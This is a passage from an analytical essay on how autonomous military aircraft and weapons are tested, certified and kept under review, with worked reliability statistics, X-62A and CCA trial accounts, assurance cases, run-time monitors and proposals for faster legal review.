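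The US Air Force combined live and simulated elements in a recent test of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that it is buying to fly alongside crewed fighters. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that one of these jets fired a real missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The test could show that the missile leaves the aircraft's internal bay safely, but not that it would hit a real aircraft trying to escape.

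### Checking the simulator

A simulator needs testing too. The basic method is to have it predict the results of some live flights, fly them, and compare. The flights should be new, because a simulator tuned to match earlier flights will match those anyway.

The Department of Defense tells testers to compare the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages. Suppose the invented aircraft has to detect a lorry from at least 2.4 kilometres away to have time to point its camera. Its average detection distance is 3 kilometres in both the simulator and live flights, but the standard deviation is 200 metres in the simulator and 600 metres in live flights. If the distances follow a bell curve, the simulated aircraft detects about one lorry in 740 too late, and the real one about one in six.

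The comparison is only as good as the live data. If the simulator predicts that programme B will succeed 95% of the time and the true figure is 85%, twenty live flights will produce 18 or more successes about 40% of the time, which the testers would probably take as confirmation of the simulator's prediction.

More simulated runs can't correct an error in the simulation. Suppose the programmers modeled camouflage nets as plain green cloth, and the simulated aircraft finds the vehicles under them on 95% of missions. After a million runs, the testers know the success rate for green cloth to within about 0.04 percentage points, but the aircraft could still succeed on only 40% of missions over real nets.

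Simulated enemies also behave as their programmers assumed. If a programmer assumed that drivers stop when they hear an aircraft, every simulated driver will stop, while real ones may head for the trees. The simulator is still useful for finding faults, since testers can use a live flight to check any failure it produces. Its successes are harder to use as evidence, because they rely on the accuracy of every part of the simulation that affected the result.

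### Live trials in stages

Live trials include things nobody thought to model, such as a vibrating camera mount or a confused operator. But they are expensive, and a mistake can destroy the aircraft or kill someone, so testers start with cheaper aircraft and safer manoeuvres.

A surrogate is a stand-in for the final aircraft. The Department of Defense describes a possible sequence in which the software first controls a simulated aircraft, then a small, inexpensive drone, then a modified fighter, and finally the aircraft it was written for. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply the position and speed data the software needs. Surrogates are good for finding faults in decision-making, but the results may not carry over to the final aircraft. A small drone may lack the computing power for the full software, and it turns much more tightly than a jet, so a search pattern that is safe for the drone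 could take the jet outside its marked area.

Testers also make the manoeuvres harder in steps. The Air Force described the November missile shot as part of a "deliberate, phased test progression" (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Crews had first flown the aircraft with inert weapons attached to check its handling, its data link to the weapon, and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely. An aircraft that follows commands precisely may still be poor at choosing its own target, so these tests provide little evidence for anything like programme C.

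The last stage is a trial with the kind of unit that will use the system. In July 2026, an experimental Air Force unit flew another of the new jets, the YFQ-44A, from a base in Nevada. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), airmen practised servicing, refuelling, loading inert missiles and relaunching, while operational testers collected data. This kind of trial can uncover problems that test pilots and the manufacturer's engineers would work around without noticing, such as a checklist that takes too long in the dark. The Air Force reported "multiple sorties" but didn't say how many there were or how many went wrong.

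### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16, operated by the Air Force Test Pilot School, that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Since December 2022 it has also served as a testbed for machine-learning pilots. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes the first flights under its project in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The software went from flying simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years, though its first opponents in the air were still simulated. The U.S. Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights with AI at the controls between 1 and 16 December.

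The DARPA project had made 21 flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. According to The Air Current, the X-62A also had a safety system, proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits.

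Officials wouldn't publish how often the AI won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that the project's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the AI "performed well" and that the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely. Zacharias (2024), in *Agility Matters*, later described the aircraft's dogfighting as "on par with an experienced F-16 pilot", but outsiders can't check this without the scores.

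The published facts support a claim about safety under supervision better than a claim about skill, but even safety is hard to quantify. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school, told reporters that crews loaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off and switched between versions of the AI in the air. This is a good way to develop software quickly, but it leaves very few trials of any one version. Even 21 flights of a single version without a failure would support a reliability of only about 90%, at 90% confidence.

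The flights exposed errors in the simulations. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, describes how pilots noticed that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the AI's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved at once.

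In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot wrote that the X-62A tests still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. The gap in sensors has since narrowed. In the HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 intercepts over eight flights.

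That figure is much more useful to a certifier than "performed well", but it is incomplete. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no success rate. If the AI made 27 independent attempts and succeeded every time, the testers could claim with 90% confidence that it succeeds at least 92% of the time in those conditions. If each flight counts as a single trial because its attempts shared the same weather and sensor settings, the bound falls to 75%. If there were also failed attempts, both bounds are too high.

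Lockheed Martin has also tested missile evasion on the X-62A. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, testing began in a simulator calibrated to the X-62A, moved to hardware in the loop, and then covered more than 100 live test points. At each point, testers compared the AI's decisions with those it had made in simulation. The company says it could feed lessons from the flights straight back into the software, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Flights used this way can't serve as an independent check on the updated software.

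These programmes have not yet produced a certificate for a machine-learning pilot. Valpiani said in 2024 that no pathway existed to certify an aircraft flown by one. The Air Force nevertheless ordered both newer jets into production in June 2026, about five months before the YFQ-42A fired its first missile. In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions and left it to work out the manoeuvres, as ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports. The combat tasks in that flight were simulated.

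### Proving that an aircraft stays inside an area

Trials sample a system's behaviour, while model checking examines all the behaviour of a model of the system. The model must have a finite number of states, and the property being checked must be stated precisely. A program then explores every sequence of events the model allows and either confirms that the property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence that breaks it.

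Take the property "never leaves the marked area". A very small model might record only the aircraft's distance from the boundary, in steps of 100 metres up to 2,000, and whether it is flying outwards or inwards. That makes 21 distances and two directions, or 42 states. The rules are:

1. The aircraft starts in the middle, 2,000 metres from the boundary, and flies outwards 200 metres at each step.
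2. At any step, a gust may carry it another 100 metres outwards.
3. If it begins a step 400 metres or less from the boundary, it turns back. The turn takes one step, during which it still moves outwards.
4. It then flies back to the middle, more slowly if there are gusts.

In calm air, the aircraft begins its turn 400 metres from the edge of the area and never gets closer than 200 metres, so a flight test on a calm day would reveal no problem. The model checker would show that three gusts in a row can take the aircraft from 800 metres to 500, then to 200, and then 100 metres outside the area.

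The engineers could then make the aircraft turn back at 600 metres. The worst sequence would take it from 700 metres to 400 and then to 100, which is still inside. The property would hold for every sequence of gusts in the model, including ones that nobody would have tested in flight.

Real software has far more states. Adding twenty yes-or-no facts to this model, such as whether the radio works, would raise the number of states from 42 to about 44 million. Engineers can simplify the model, but they may leave out something that matters.

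Statistical model checking, an alternative for large models, runs the model many times with random events and counts how often the property fails. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of a gust. With the original 400-metre rule, the aircraft leaves the area on about 0.39% of its outward trips, so 10,000 simulated trips would include about 39 exits. If a revised design makes 2,995 trips without leaving, the earlier rule for clean trials gives 95% confidence that it leaves on fewer than one trip in 1,000.

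The result is an estimate, and producing it requires knowing how often gusts occur, while ordinary model checking requires only knowing which gusts are possible. If the true chance of a gust is 30% rather than the assumed 10%, the original design leaves the area on about 3.9% of trips, ten times as often as the testers think. Running another million trips with the 10% figure would not reveal the error.

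### What a proof leaves out

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) states the main limitation of formal proof: "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system." The proof for the 600-metre rule assumes that a gust adds at most 100 metres. If gusts can add 200, the aircraft can leave the permitted area. The proof also assumes that the aircraft's position data is accurate, and an error of more than 100 metres could put the aircraft outside the area. An enemy could cause such an error by interfering with satellite navigation, without touching the software.

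Some requirements are also hard to state precisely enough for a formal proof. Engineers can define the boundary of an area with coordinates, but nobody has a precise definition of how a lorry looks in a photograph. Formal proof is therefore much more useful for the part of programme B that steers than for the part that recognises vehicles.

Proof is especially helpful for faults that arise between components. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe such a fault in a driverless car, involving three components. One planned the path, another braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and a third limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray towards the barrier. The brakes then slowed the car, which limited the steering even more, and the car could end up stuck in the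 junction. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault, because each component worked as intended and the fault appeared only in particular conditions.

Writing the properties down can also reveal that they conflict. The same researchers found that Singapore's driving handbooks advise leaving a metre when passing a parked vehicle but forbid crossing a double white line. On a narrow road, a car stuck behind a badly parked vehicle can't pass without breaking one of these rules. Programme B could have a similar conflict if the aircraft must stay in its area and turn away from any other aircraft within 500 metres. Near the boundary, it may be able to turn away only by leaving the area. A model that included both aircraft would expose the conflict before anyone flew, and people could decide which rule should take priority.

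### An assurance case for programme B

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence by dividing the main claim into smaller ones. A useful case also states what would prove each smaller claim wrong.

For the invented aircraft, the main claim might be, with 90% confidence, that programme B is at least 85% reliable over flat open ground in daylight and light wind with no jamming. A short version of the case could look like this.

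| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays in the marked area | Model check of the turn-back rule; 20 flights near the boundary | Position errors over 100 metres, or stronger gusts than the model allows |
| The camera covers the whole area | 10,000 simulated searches, compared with the recorded tracks of 20 flights | The simulator ignores how the camera tilts in turns |
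| The vision system recognises the vehicles | Photographs from places absent from its training data; flights over parked vehicles | The test vehicles were easier to see than real ones |
| Reports give the right locations and arrive in time | Hardware-in-the-loop tests with the real radio; a trial with a real unit | A busy network delays reports more than the test network did |
| The complete search succeeds at least 85% of the time | 100 live flights, of which 90 passed | The flights were unusually easy, or the testers miscounted the vehicles |

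The 90 passes in 100 flights in the last row are enough for the main claim by the standard calculation, but those flights may not include three consecutive gusts near the boundary, which the model check covers. The other rows also help when something changes. If engineers replace the radio, they have to repeat the tests in the fourth row and fly some complete searches, but they can probably keep the photographs.

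Setting out the argument can expose a missing sub-claim. Suppose a lorry drives across the area during the search. The aircraft might photograph it twice and report two lorries, even though it stayed in the area, covered all of it, recognised the lorry both times and sent both reports correctly. The first four sub-claims would all be true, but the search would still fail. The argument needs either another sub-claim about moving vehicles or a main claim restricted to parked ones.

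The doubts deserve as much work as the evidence. Someone has to measure the position error and ask an independent observer to count the vehicles. Otherwise, the right-hand column only lists worries that nobody has investigated. The Department of Defense acknowledges that keeping such a case complete and current takes a lot of time, and that cases for complex systems become hard to manage.

### One number for the whole argument

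The 90% confidence level in the main claim is calculated from the 100 flights, assuming they were independent and representative. It doesn't account for the chance that an assumption in another row is wrong. Some assessors would like a single figure for the whole argument, such as "we are 80% confident that the main claim is true". The Department of Defense lists calculating such a figure among the difficulties of assurance cases, because the calculation has to include subjective judgements.

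There are good reasons to try to express the combined evidence as a single probability. A commander has to make one decision, and "80% confident" is easier to use than a five-row table. Assessors who use numbers can also see where they disagree. If one gives the vision system a 2% chance of failing its sub-claim and another gives it 30%, they can find out why. A rough estimate can also guide spending, since it makes little sense to refine a proof that is 99% certain while the evidence about vehicles is 70% certain.

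One objection is that the total can depend on how the author arranged the table. Suppose an assessor is 98% confident in each of five independent sub-claims. Multiplying gives about 90% for all five. If the author splits each sub-claim into two and the assessor, out of habit, gives each of the ten 98%, the total falls to about 82%, even though the aircraft and the evidence are the same. In principle, the assessor should be more confident in each smaller claim, but people rarely adjust their judgements so exactly.

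The more serious objection is that evidence from different methods may rest on the same assumption. In the table, the first, second and fourth rows all depend on satellite positions. If the flight recorder and the autopilot use the same receiver, an error in it will make both show the aircraft in the right place, and all three sub-claims could fail together.

A flaw shared by simulations and live flights can greatly increase the chance that both are misleading. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that programme B's simulations are misleading, and a 10% chance that its live flights are. If the two are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 1%. But suppose the testers flew over twenty lorries lent by the army, and the programmers copied the same lorries into the simulator. If there is a 5% chance that those lorries are much easier to see than the enemy's, there is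 at least a 5% chance that both methods are misleading. If each method's total is still 10% and their other flaws are independent, the chance that both are misleading is about 5.3%, more than five times the first estimate.

Assessors should probably keep a single number, though some engineers would give it up, much as the engineers Littlewood and Strigini described wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults. Assessors who refuse to multiply still have to decide whether the evidence is enough, and they may forget the lorries just as easily. But a total is of little use unless the assessor lists the shared assumptions and counts each of them once.

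The testers can also use the list to see where more work would help. If they removed every other doubt about the simulator and the flights, the 5% from the lorries would remain. If they instead borrowed different lorries from an ally and reduced only that shared doubt, to 1%, the chance that both methods are misleading would fall to about 1.3%.

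## Issuing a rating and keeping it valid after fielding

A commander choosing an aircraft for the next morning won't read a whole assurance case, so the certifier has to fit the findings on one page.

### A sample certificate

For the invented aircraft, the page might look like this.

| | A: photograph a route | B: search and report | C: attack a radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Certified | Certified | Refused |
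| Envelope | Daylight, no haze, wind up to 20 knots | Flat open ground, daylight, wind up to 10 knots, no jamming or nets | Requested: open desert, daylight, wind up to 10 knots |
| Flights passed | 69 of 70 | 90 of 100 | 5 of 10 |
| Lower bound on reliability | 94% | 85% | 26% |
| Confidence level | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Software version | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Expiry | 24 months after issue | 12 months after issue | None |
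| Known failures | Blurred photographs in tight turns | Counts moving lorries twice; under nets, succeeds on only 40% of missions | Attacked a bus beside the dummy radar on one flight |

The developers wanted a 90% rating for programme C, but five passes in ten support a claim of only 26%. One attack on a bus in ten flights is compatible with a true rate of wrong attacks as high as 34%. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, one advantage of task-based certification is that an authority can withhold a certificate for one task when the system has not proved trustworthy enough at it. The refusal for programme C does not affect the findings for A and B.

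A commander should treat a refused rating and a missing one alike, as uncertified, but the remedies differ. Engineers need to repair programme C, which was refused a rating. The certificate doesn't mention programme B at night because nobody has flown it at night, so programme B may need only some night flights.

If a commander wants to search a plain at midday, they first check the software version, since a technician may have installed version 4.3 the night before. They then check the expiry date, the ground and the wind forecast. If any of these falls outside the rating's terms, the 85% doesn't apply. If they all match, 85% is a cautious lower bound on the long-run success rate, but the commander still can't tell which searches will fail. At that rate, and with independent failures, ten searches in a row would all succeed only about 20% of the time, so a plan that needs all ten is a poor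 one. The known failures also help the commander interpret the results. For example, if six lorries are reported on a busy road, there may be only five.

### What a grade leaves out

Printing "high" or "low" instead of a number hides differences between programmes, though some authorities might prefer it because a tired officer can read it at a glance. If "high" means a lower bound of at least 85%, programmes A and B would both be rated "high", although B may fail two and a half times as often as A. Nobody could calculate the chance of ten successful searches from the word "high", either.

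Low grades leave out even more information. An aircraft that has flown five times without a failure has a lower bound of 63% at 90% confidence, and so does one that has passed 70 flights out of 100. Both would be graded "low", but the first may be excellent and need only more testing to show it, while the second fails about three times in ten and more testing won't change that. Because the lower bound alone can't distinguish them, the certificate also gives the number of flights. A grade does little harm if it appears alongside these figures.

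### What a run-time monitor does

The commander checks the envelope before take-off, but the wind can rise afterwards. A run-time monitor repeats the check throughout the flight:

1. It measures the conditions that its sensors can detect, such as wind, light, position and the strength of the radio link.
2. It compares them with the envelope, leaving a margin for error. If the certificate allows 10 knots and the wind sensor can be wrong by 2, the monitor's limit should be 8.
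3. If everything is inside the limits, the programme continues.
4. If something is outside them and there is time, the aircraft circles at a safe height and hands control back to an operator.
5. If nobody answers within a set time, or the danger is immediate, it aborts and carries out a planned response, such as flying home.

Suppose the aircraft has 1,000 encounters while running programme B, and 100 of them fall outside the envelope. A monitor that catches 95% of these will stop 95 and let 5 through. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, it will stop 45 valid runs, so about a third of its 140 stops will be false alarms. Of the 860 runs that continue, fewer than 1% are outside the envelope, compared with 10% without a monitor.

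Whether this is an improvement depends on how the commander values a stopped run. Assume the search succeeds 85% of the time inside the envelope and 40% outside it.

| | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Successful searches | 805 | 729 |
| Failed searches | 195 | 131 |
| Stopped runs | 0 | 140 |

The monitor prevents 64 failures but also stops 76 runs that would have succeeded. That is probably a good trade-off if a failed search means telling soldiers that a road is clear when it isn't. It would be a bad one for programme A, where a failure means a lost photograph. The certificate also has to include the rule for counting stopped runs. Otherwise, the developers could quote an 85% success rate for the runs the aircraft finished, although only 73% of the searches the commander ordered succeeded.

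Engineers can make the monitor stricter. If it caught 99% of the bad encounters and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, only one bad encounter would get through, but 180 valid runs would stop, and crews would be tempted to switch it off. The 95% catch rate is an average over the bad encounters in the test, so an enemy could lower it, as with the camouflage nets. By the earlier rule, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of bad encounters, testers need it to catch 59 out of 59.

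### When stopping is the dangerous part

Handing back control or aborting a task is safe only if the fallback action is safe. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, imagine a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection. The drone may land on a delivery robot moving through the same streets, so a rule meant to make the drone safe could cause an accident. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone will make more of these landings in a city than in a suburb.

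They modelled the streets as a grid and treated two probabilities as variables, the chance of losing the connection at each step and the chance of getting it back. For each pair of values, software computed the drone's best strategy and how often it would deliver the package without landing on the robot. When they set the two probabilities equal, the drone succeeded at least about 93% of the time. A certifier could use such a model to set a limit, for instance that the drone may fly only where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15%.

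Changing the fallback worked better. If the drone can land on flat roofs, it can wait on one until the way to the next is clear, and the model then gives a safe strategy whatever the two probabilities are. But the drone may wait so long for the robot to move that the designers would have to add the drone's battery to the model.

Weapons have worse versions of this problem. A loitering munition that can't land has to come down somewhere with its warhead. In programme C, an aircraft that breaks off close to a working radar may have to fly back past the missiles that the radar guides. An "abort" involves two decisions, whether to withhold fire and where to fly next, which would be better treated separately. Withholding fire is nearly always safe for people on the ground, and the monitor can order it immediately. Where to fly next depends on fuel, terrain and the enemy, so testers have to try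 that decision in the same range of conditions as the programme itself.

### What ends a rating

A monitor can detect wind outside the envelope, but it may not detect that the certificate no longer matches the aircraft. Four kinds of change should end or at least suspend a rating.

New software is the most obvious change that could invalidate a rating. Engineers normally run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. If the new version only changes the format of the aircraft's reports, a few of these may be enough. Retraining is harder to judge because it can slightly shift every output of the vision system without changing a line of code. The version number on the certificate therefore has to identify the trained model and its training data as well as the code.

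Such records have a partial precedent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires development teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction covers tools that help to write software, but a certifier would want the same information about a model on board a weapon.

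A new sensor can invalidate a rating even if it is better than the old one. A sharper camera gives the vision system images unlike those it was trained on, and performance may fall until engineers retrain it.

The fourth change happens outside the aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, McKee and Colclough, recounts a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the targeting system stops recognising them. The weapon has not changed, and every result on its certificate is still true of bare tanks, but the rating is no longer useful. Somebody has to watch for such tactics and have the power to suspend a certificate the same day.

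McKee and Colclough discuss a separate check, the legal review, which determines whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. Under Army rules, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate the earlier legal opinion. Retraining the system to recognise tanks with tyres might change neither, so the legal opinion could remain valid even if the capability rating lapsed. They leave open when retraining calls for a new legal review.

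### Reusing old evidence

Restarting the trials after every change would waste a lot of good evidence. The certifier can keep some of it by counting each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose version 4.2 flew 200 trials without a failure, and the certifier decides that each is worth 0.3 of a trial of version 4.3, so the 200 count as 60. A claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence needs 299 trials without a failure, as worked out earlier, so version 4.3 must still fly 239 without one.

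The 0.3 is a judgement because it can't be calculated from the flights. After two hundred clean flights of the old version and a few dozen of the new one, the two might be nearly identical, or the new one might have a rare fault that the old one lacked. It is useful to run both versions on the same recordings and count how often they disagree, but someone still has to decide how much a disagreement on 3% of the pictures matters. Tate and colleagues don't say how much weight a system's operating history should have either.

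The choice matters a good deal. The last column of this table gives the confidence the new flights would support if the old evidence proved worthless.

| Weight of each old trial | 200 old trials count as | New clean flights needed | Confidence from new flights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 279 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 239 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 199 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 160 | 139 | 75% |

A developer who argues for a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.3 is asking to skip 100 flights. The certifier should set the weight before the new flights begin and print it on the certificate with the figure in the last column. Discounting old failures calls for more caution than discounting old successes. If the old version failed three times, a weight of 0.3 would count those failures as about one. A careful certifier would count all three unless the engineers could show that they had fixed the cause.

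### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis and colleagues propose replacing one-time certification with dynamic certification, in which the authority keeps a list of which uses are permitted in which contexts and revises it for as long as the system is in service. They compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses under close oversight, then for broader ones as evidence accumulates.

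Their scheme has three stages. In early-phase testing, engineers work in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting. They check that the system's parts work as designed and build a model of the whole system, including what counts as success in each context. In transitional testing, they take the system into the real world under heavy supervision and look for places where it fails. For programme B, this would mean flying over scrapyards and orchards because they are difficult. In confirmatory testing, ordinary users operate the system, restricted only by the permitted list, while testers monitor how reliable it is and whether it does what the users want.

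That last check is validation in ordinary use. If programme B reports every burnt-out wreck on the plain as a vehicle, as its specification allows, the engineers go back to the first stage and redefine "vehicle".

The main difference between this scheme and the graded licences described earlier is that designers go back and revise their analysis, whereas the licences mainly expand what is permitted. For the delivery drone, the designers first assume that losing and regaining the connection are equally likely, then learn from real flights that the chances differ. They return to the model, recompute the results, and may shorten the list of permitted places or fit a better radio.

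The scheme remains a proposal, and its worked example is two robots on a small grid. Bakirtzis and colleagues write that once modelling and testing agree, dynamic certification has ensured that the system will behave acceptably. This claim is too strong, because a model and a test can agree when both contain the same error. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because a drug company doesn't change the drug every fortnight during a trial. For programme C, the confirmatory stage would mean real attacks, so testers would have to rely on exercises or on logs of would-be targets, as described earlier.

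### Systems that learn after fielding

All of this assumes that the aircraft changes only when engineers change it, but some systems can keep learning while they operate. The Department of Defense calls this dynamic learning and says it is not yet widespread. Its guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Nobody may notice the change until the vehicle fails to cross a ploughed field.

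Test results for such a system describe it only at the time of testing. Its performance can later drift gradually in some conditions. It can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites nearly everything it learned in its original training. Its ability to handle rare but important situations is especially vulnerable. If programme C ran for six months in empty desert, the aircraft might lose its ability to recognise a bus, because it would not have encountered one in that time.

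Learning also makes aircraft in the same fleet diverge. Ten aircraft that leave the factory with the same software will have had ten different sets of experiences after a month, so a trial of one is weaker evidence about the other nine. Being able to test one machine as a stand-in for the rest was one of the few advantages that machines had over pilots for the certifier.

The simplest answer is to turn learning off in service, collect the data, retrain at base and treat the result as a new version. But the guidebook recognises that a weapon unable to adapt responds predictably to the enemy, who may exploit that. If a military does want learning in the field, Tate and colleagues suggest re-testing at intervals, after particular events, or both. A monitor could also compare the system's decisions with an independent standard and trigger a recall when the two diverge. If a re-test shows that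 the system has become dependable in fewer contexts than before, the military may be able to reset it to its original state.

Every re-test should include rare cases such as the bus, because the system is likely to forget them. Testers should also switch learning off during the re-test or use new scenarios each time, because otherwise the aircraft may learn the test itself.

### Updates that outrun reviews

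In Ukraine, new versions can appear faster than testers can rate them. *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026), an interview with two analysts from a Kyiv defence institute, describes a platoon commander who sends the manufacturer a 15-second video of a failing ground vehicle. In ideal conditions, a software patch or a new part arrives within days. Units also alter the software themselves, so the manufacturer may not know what is running at the front. The overall cycle of new drones and new defences is a little slower. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the US think tank CNA, estimates that each cycle takes two weeks to three months (Trench Art, *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War*).

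This works badly with strict ratings, as the weights in the previous example show. Suppose the engineers issue an update every two weeks, and each one cuts the weight of all earlier evidence to 0.3 of what it was. To keep the equivalent of 299 clean trials, the testers need 210 new clean flights per update, with older evidence supplying the other 90 or so. At ten flights a day that takes three weeks, so they would never catch up. But a claim of 90% reliability at 90% confidence needs only 22 clean trials, which the testers could maintain with 16 new clean flights per update, flown in two days. Testers can therefore keep ordinary performance ratings valid at a wartime rate of updates, but they can't do the same for claims about very rare failures unless someone can justify a much higher weight.

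Most current proposals are about the speed of legal review. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), the law professor Michael Meier objects that senior Pentagon lawyers conduct all the reviews. He would let lawyers with units in the field do them, and would consider a new review only after a significant change. McKee and Colclough suggest something similar for the Army. In one variant, headquarters would review a base system and lawyers in the theatre of war would review modifications to it. They would also set up a board to prioritize urgent cases.

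These reforms could remove weeks of waiting for a signature, but testers would still have to fly the trials. "Significant" is also hard to apply to a learned component. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that small changes to a dataset or training process can alter a model's behaviour considerably, in ways that are hard to interpret. A change that looks minor may therefore need a full test.

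Wood and Hamilton propose reviewing weapons while firms develop them. Militaries would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, which could consult them whenever they chose. The evidence the advisers help assemble would serve the legal review, the senior policy review that the US directive on autonomous weapons requires, and test and evaluation. They argue that if review starts only when a weapon is ready for use, testing can take longer than the firm needs to build the next version, and if the reviewers find a fault, the firm has to rework every version built on the faulty one.

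This would probably save time. An adviser could settle in the first month how to score an abandoned attack, and the firm could start keeping the right logs. But the adviser is brought in only "at a company's discretion", and a firm with a doubtful vision system has the most reason not to ask. If it does, the adviser may spend a year helping with the design and then find it awkward to tell a review board that the design is bad. The military could reduce this problem by barring advisers from reviewing systems they worked on. The proposal also does little about changes that soldiers make at the front, where there is no adviser. It can't shorten the test flights either, though Wood and Hamilton don't claim that it would, and they say it is no silver bullet.

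Pressure for speed is growing. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a memorandum of 30 September that orders, among other things, a prototype acquisition process built around rapid testing and fielding.

A commander facing tanks covered in tyres may be right not to wait for a patch to be fully certified. Suppose the certified version now finds one tank in five, and a patched version has flown ten times without a failure. Those flights support a claim, at 90% confidence, that the patched version succeeds at least 79% of the time. The evidence is weak, but the patched version is still a much better choice than the certified one. An authority could license it for that front for a month, with a certificate showing the ten flights and the 79% figure. The authority can relax its licensing requirements in an emergency, but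 if the certificate overstated the evidence, the commander would have no way of knowing what risk the authority had accepted.

### Learning from service

Once a version is in use, each mission may serve as another trial. Suppose programme B, with its floor of 85%, succeeds on 35 of its first 50 missions. If its reliability were exactly 85%, it would do this badly in only about one in 180 sets of 50 missions. The certifier should suspend the rating and examine the 15 failures. If 12 of them happened near farm buildings, a narrower envelope may be enough. If they are scattered, the test flights were probably easier than the combat missions, and the certifier has to lower the floor for the whole envelope.

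Combat records are a poor source for the mission outcomes that the calculation needs. If programme B reports six vehicles, a patrol may go and find them, but if the programme misses one, nobody learns of it unless the vehicle turns up later. Suppose the aircraft succeeds on 70 missions out of 100, and analysts can establish the outcome of 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. The records will show 63 successes and 9 failures, a success rate of 88%. Recording more missions in the same way would make the certifier more confident in the wrong rate. A safer approach starts from the 28 missions with no known outcome. The success rate was 63% if they all failed and 91% if they all succeeded, and the records alone can't narrow that range.

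Even a closely studied attack can leave the main facts uncertain. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing two people according to the first reports and three according to a later New York Times investigation. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises the investigation, which reported that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its software had then picked the target. Commanders and forensic specialists inferred this from the wreckage, which included a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be image-recognition software, and they believe the drone was aiming at propane tanks. A certifier scoring the attack from outside would not know for sure what the drone had selected, or what its operators had wanted it to select.

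Commanders also choose where to send a weapon. If they use programme B only on days when they expect it to work, its record will overstate how well it performs on an ordinary day. Manufacturers also choose what to report. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk warn that "Tested in Ukraine" has nearly become a vague marketing label. It can describe a system that front-line units used over several rotations and improved until it survived Russian jamming, or a drone that a company flew once in a field near Lviv before taking a photograph with an officer.

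Anyone who plans to judge weapons by their combat results has to deal with these gaps first, and much of the remedy is routine. The aircraft can log every mission, including those it aborted, along with the software version and the conditions the monitor measured. Each month, the military can then pick a few missions at random, before anyone knows how they went, and send a second aircraft or a patrol to find out what was there. Twenty missions checked this way may be more useful to a certifier than several hundred that crews reported because something had gone well.

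## Who decides whether the evidence is enough

Checking twenty missions at random gives a military better evidence about its weapon, but several people still have to decide whether that evidence is good enough. They ask different questions about the same flights.

### Four decisions about one weapon

| Decision | Question | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | How well did the weapon perform, and in which conditions? | Testers can report failure, but others decide what to do about it |
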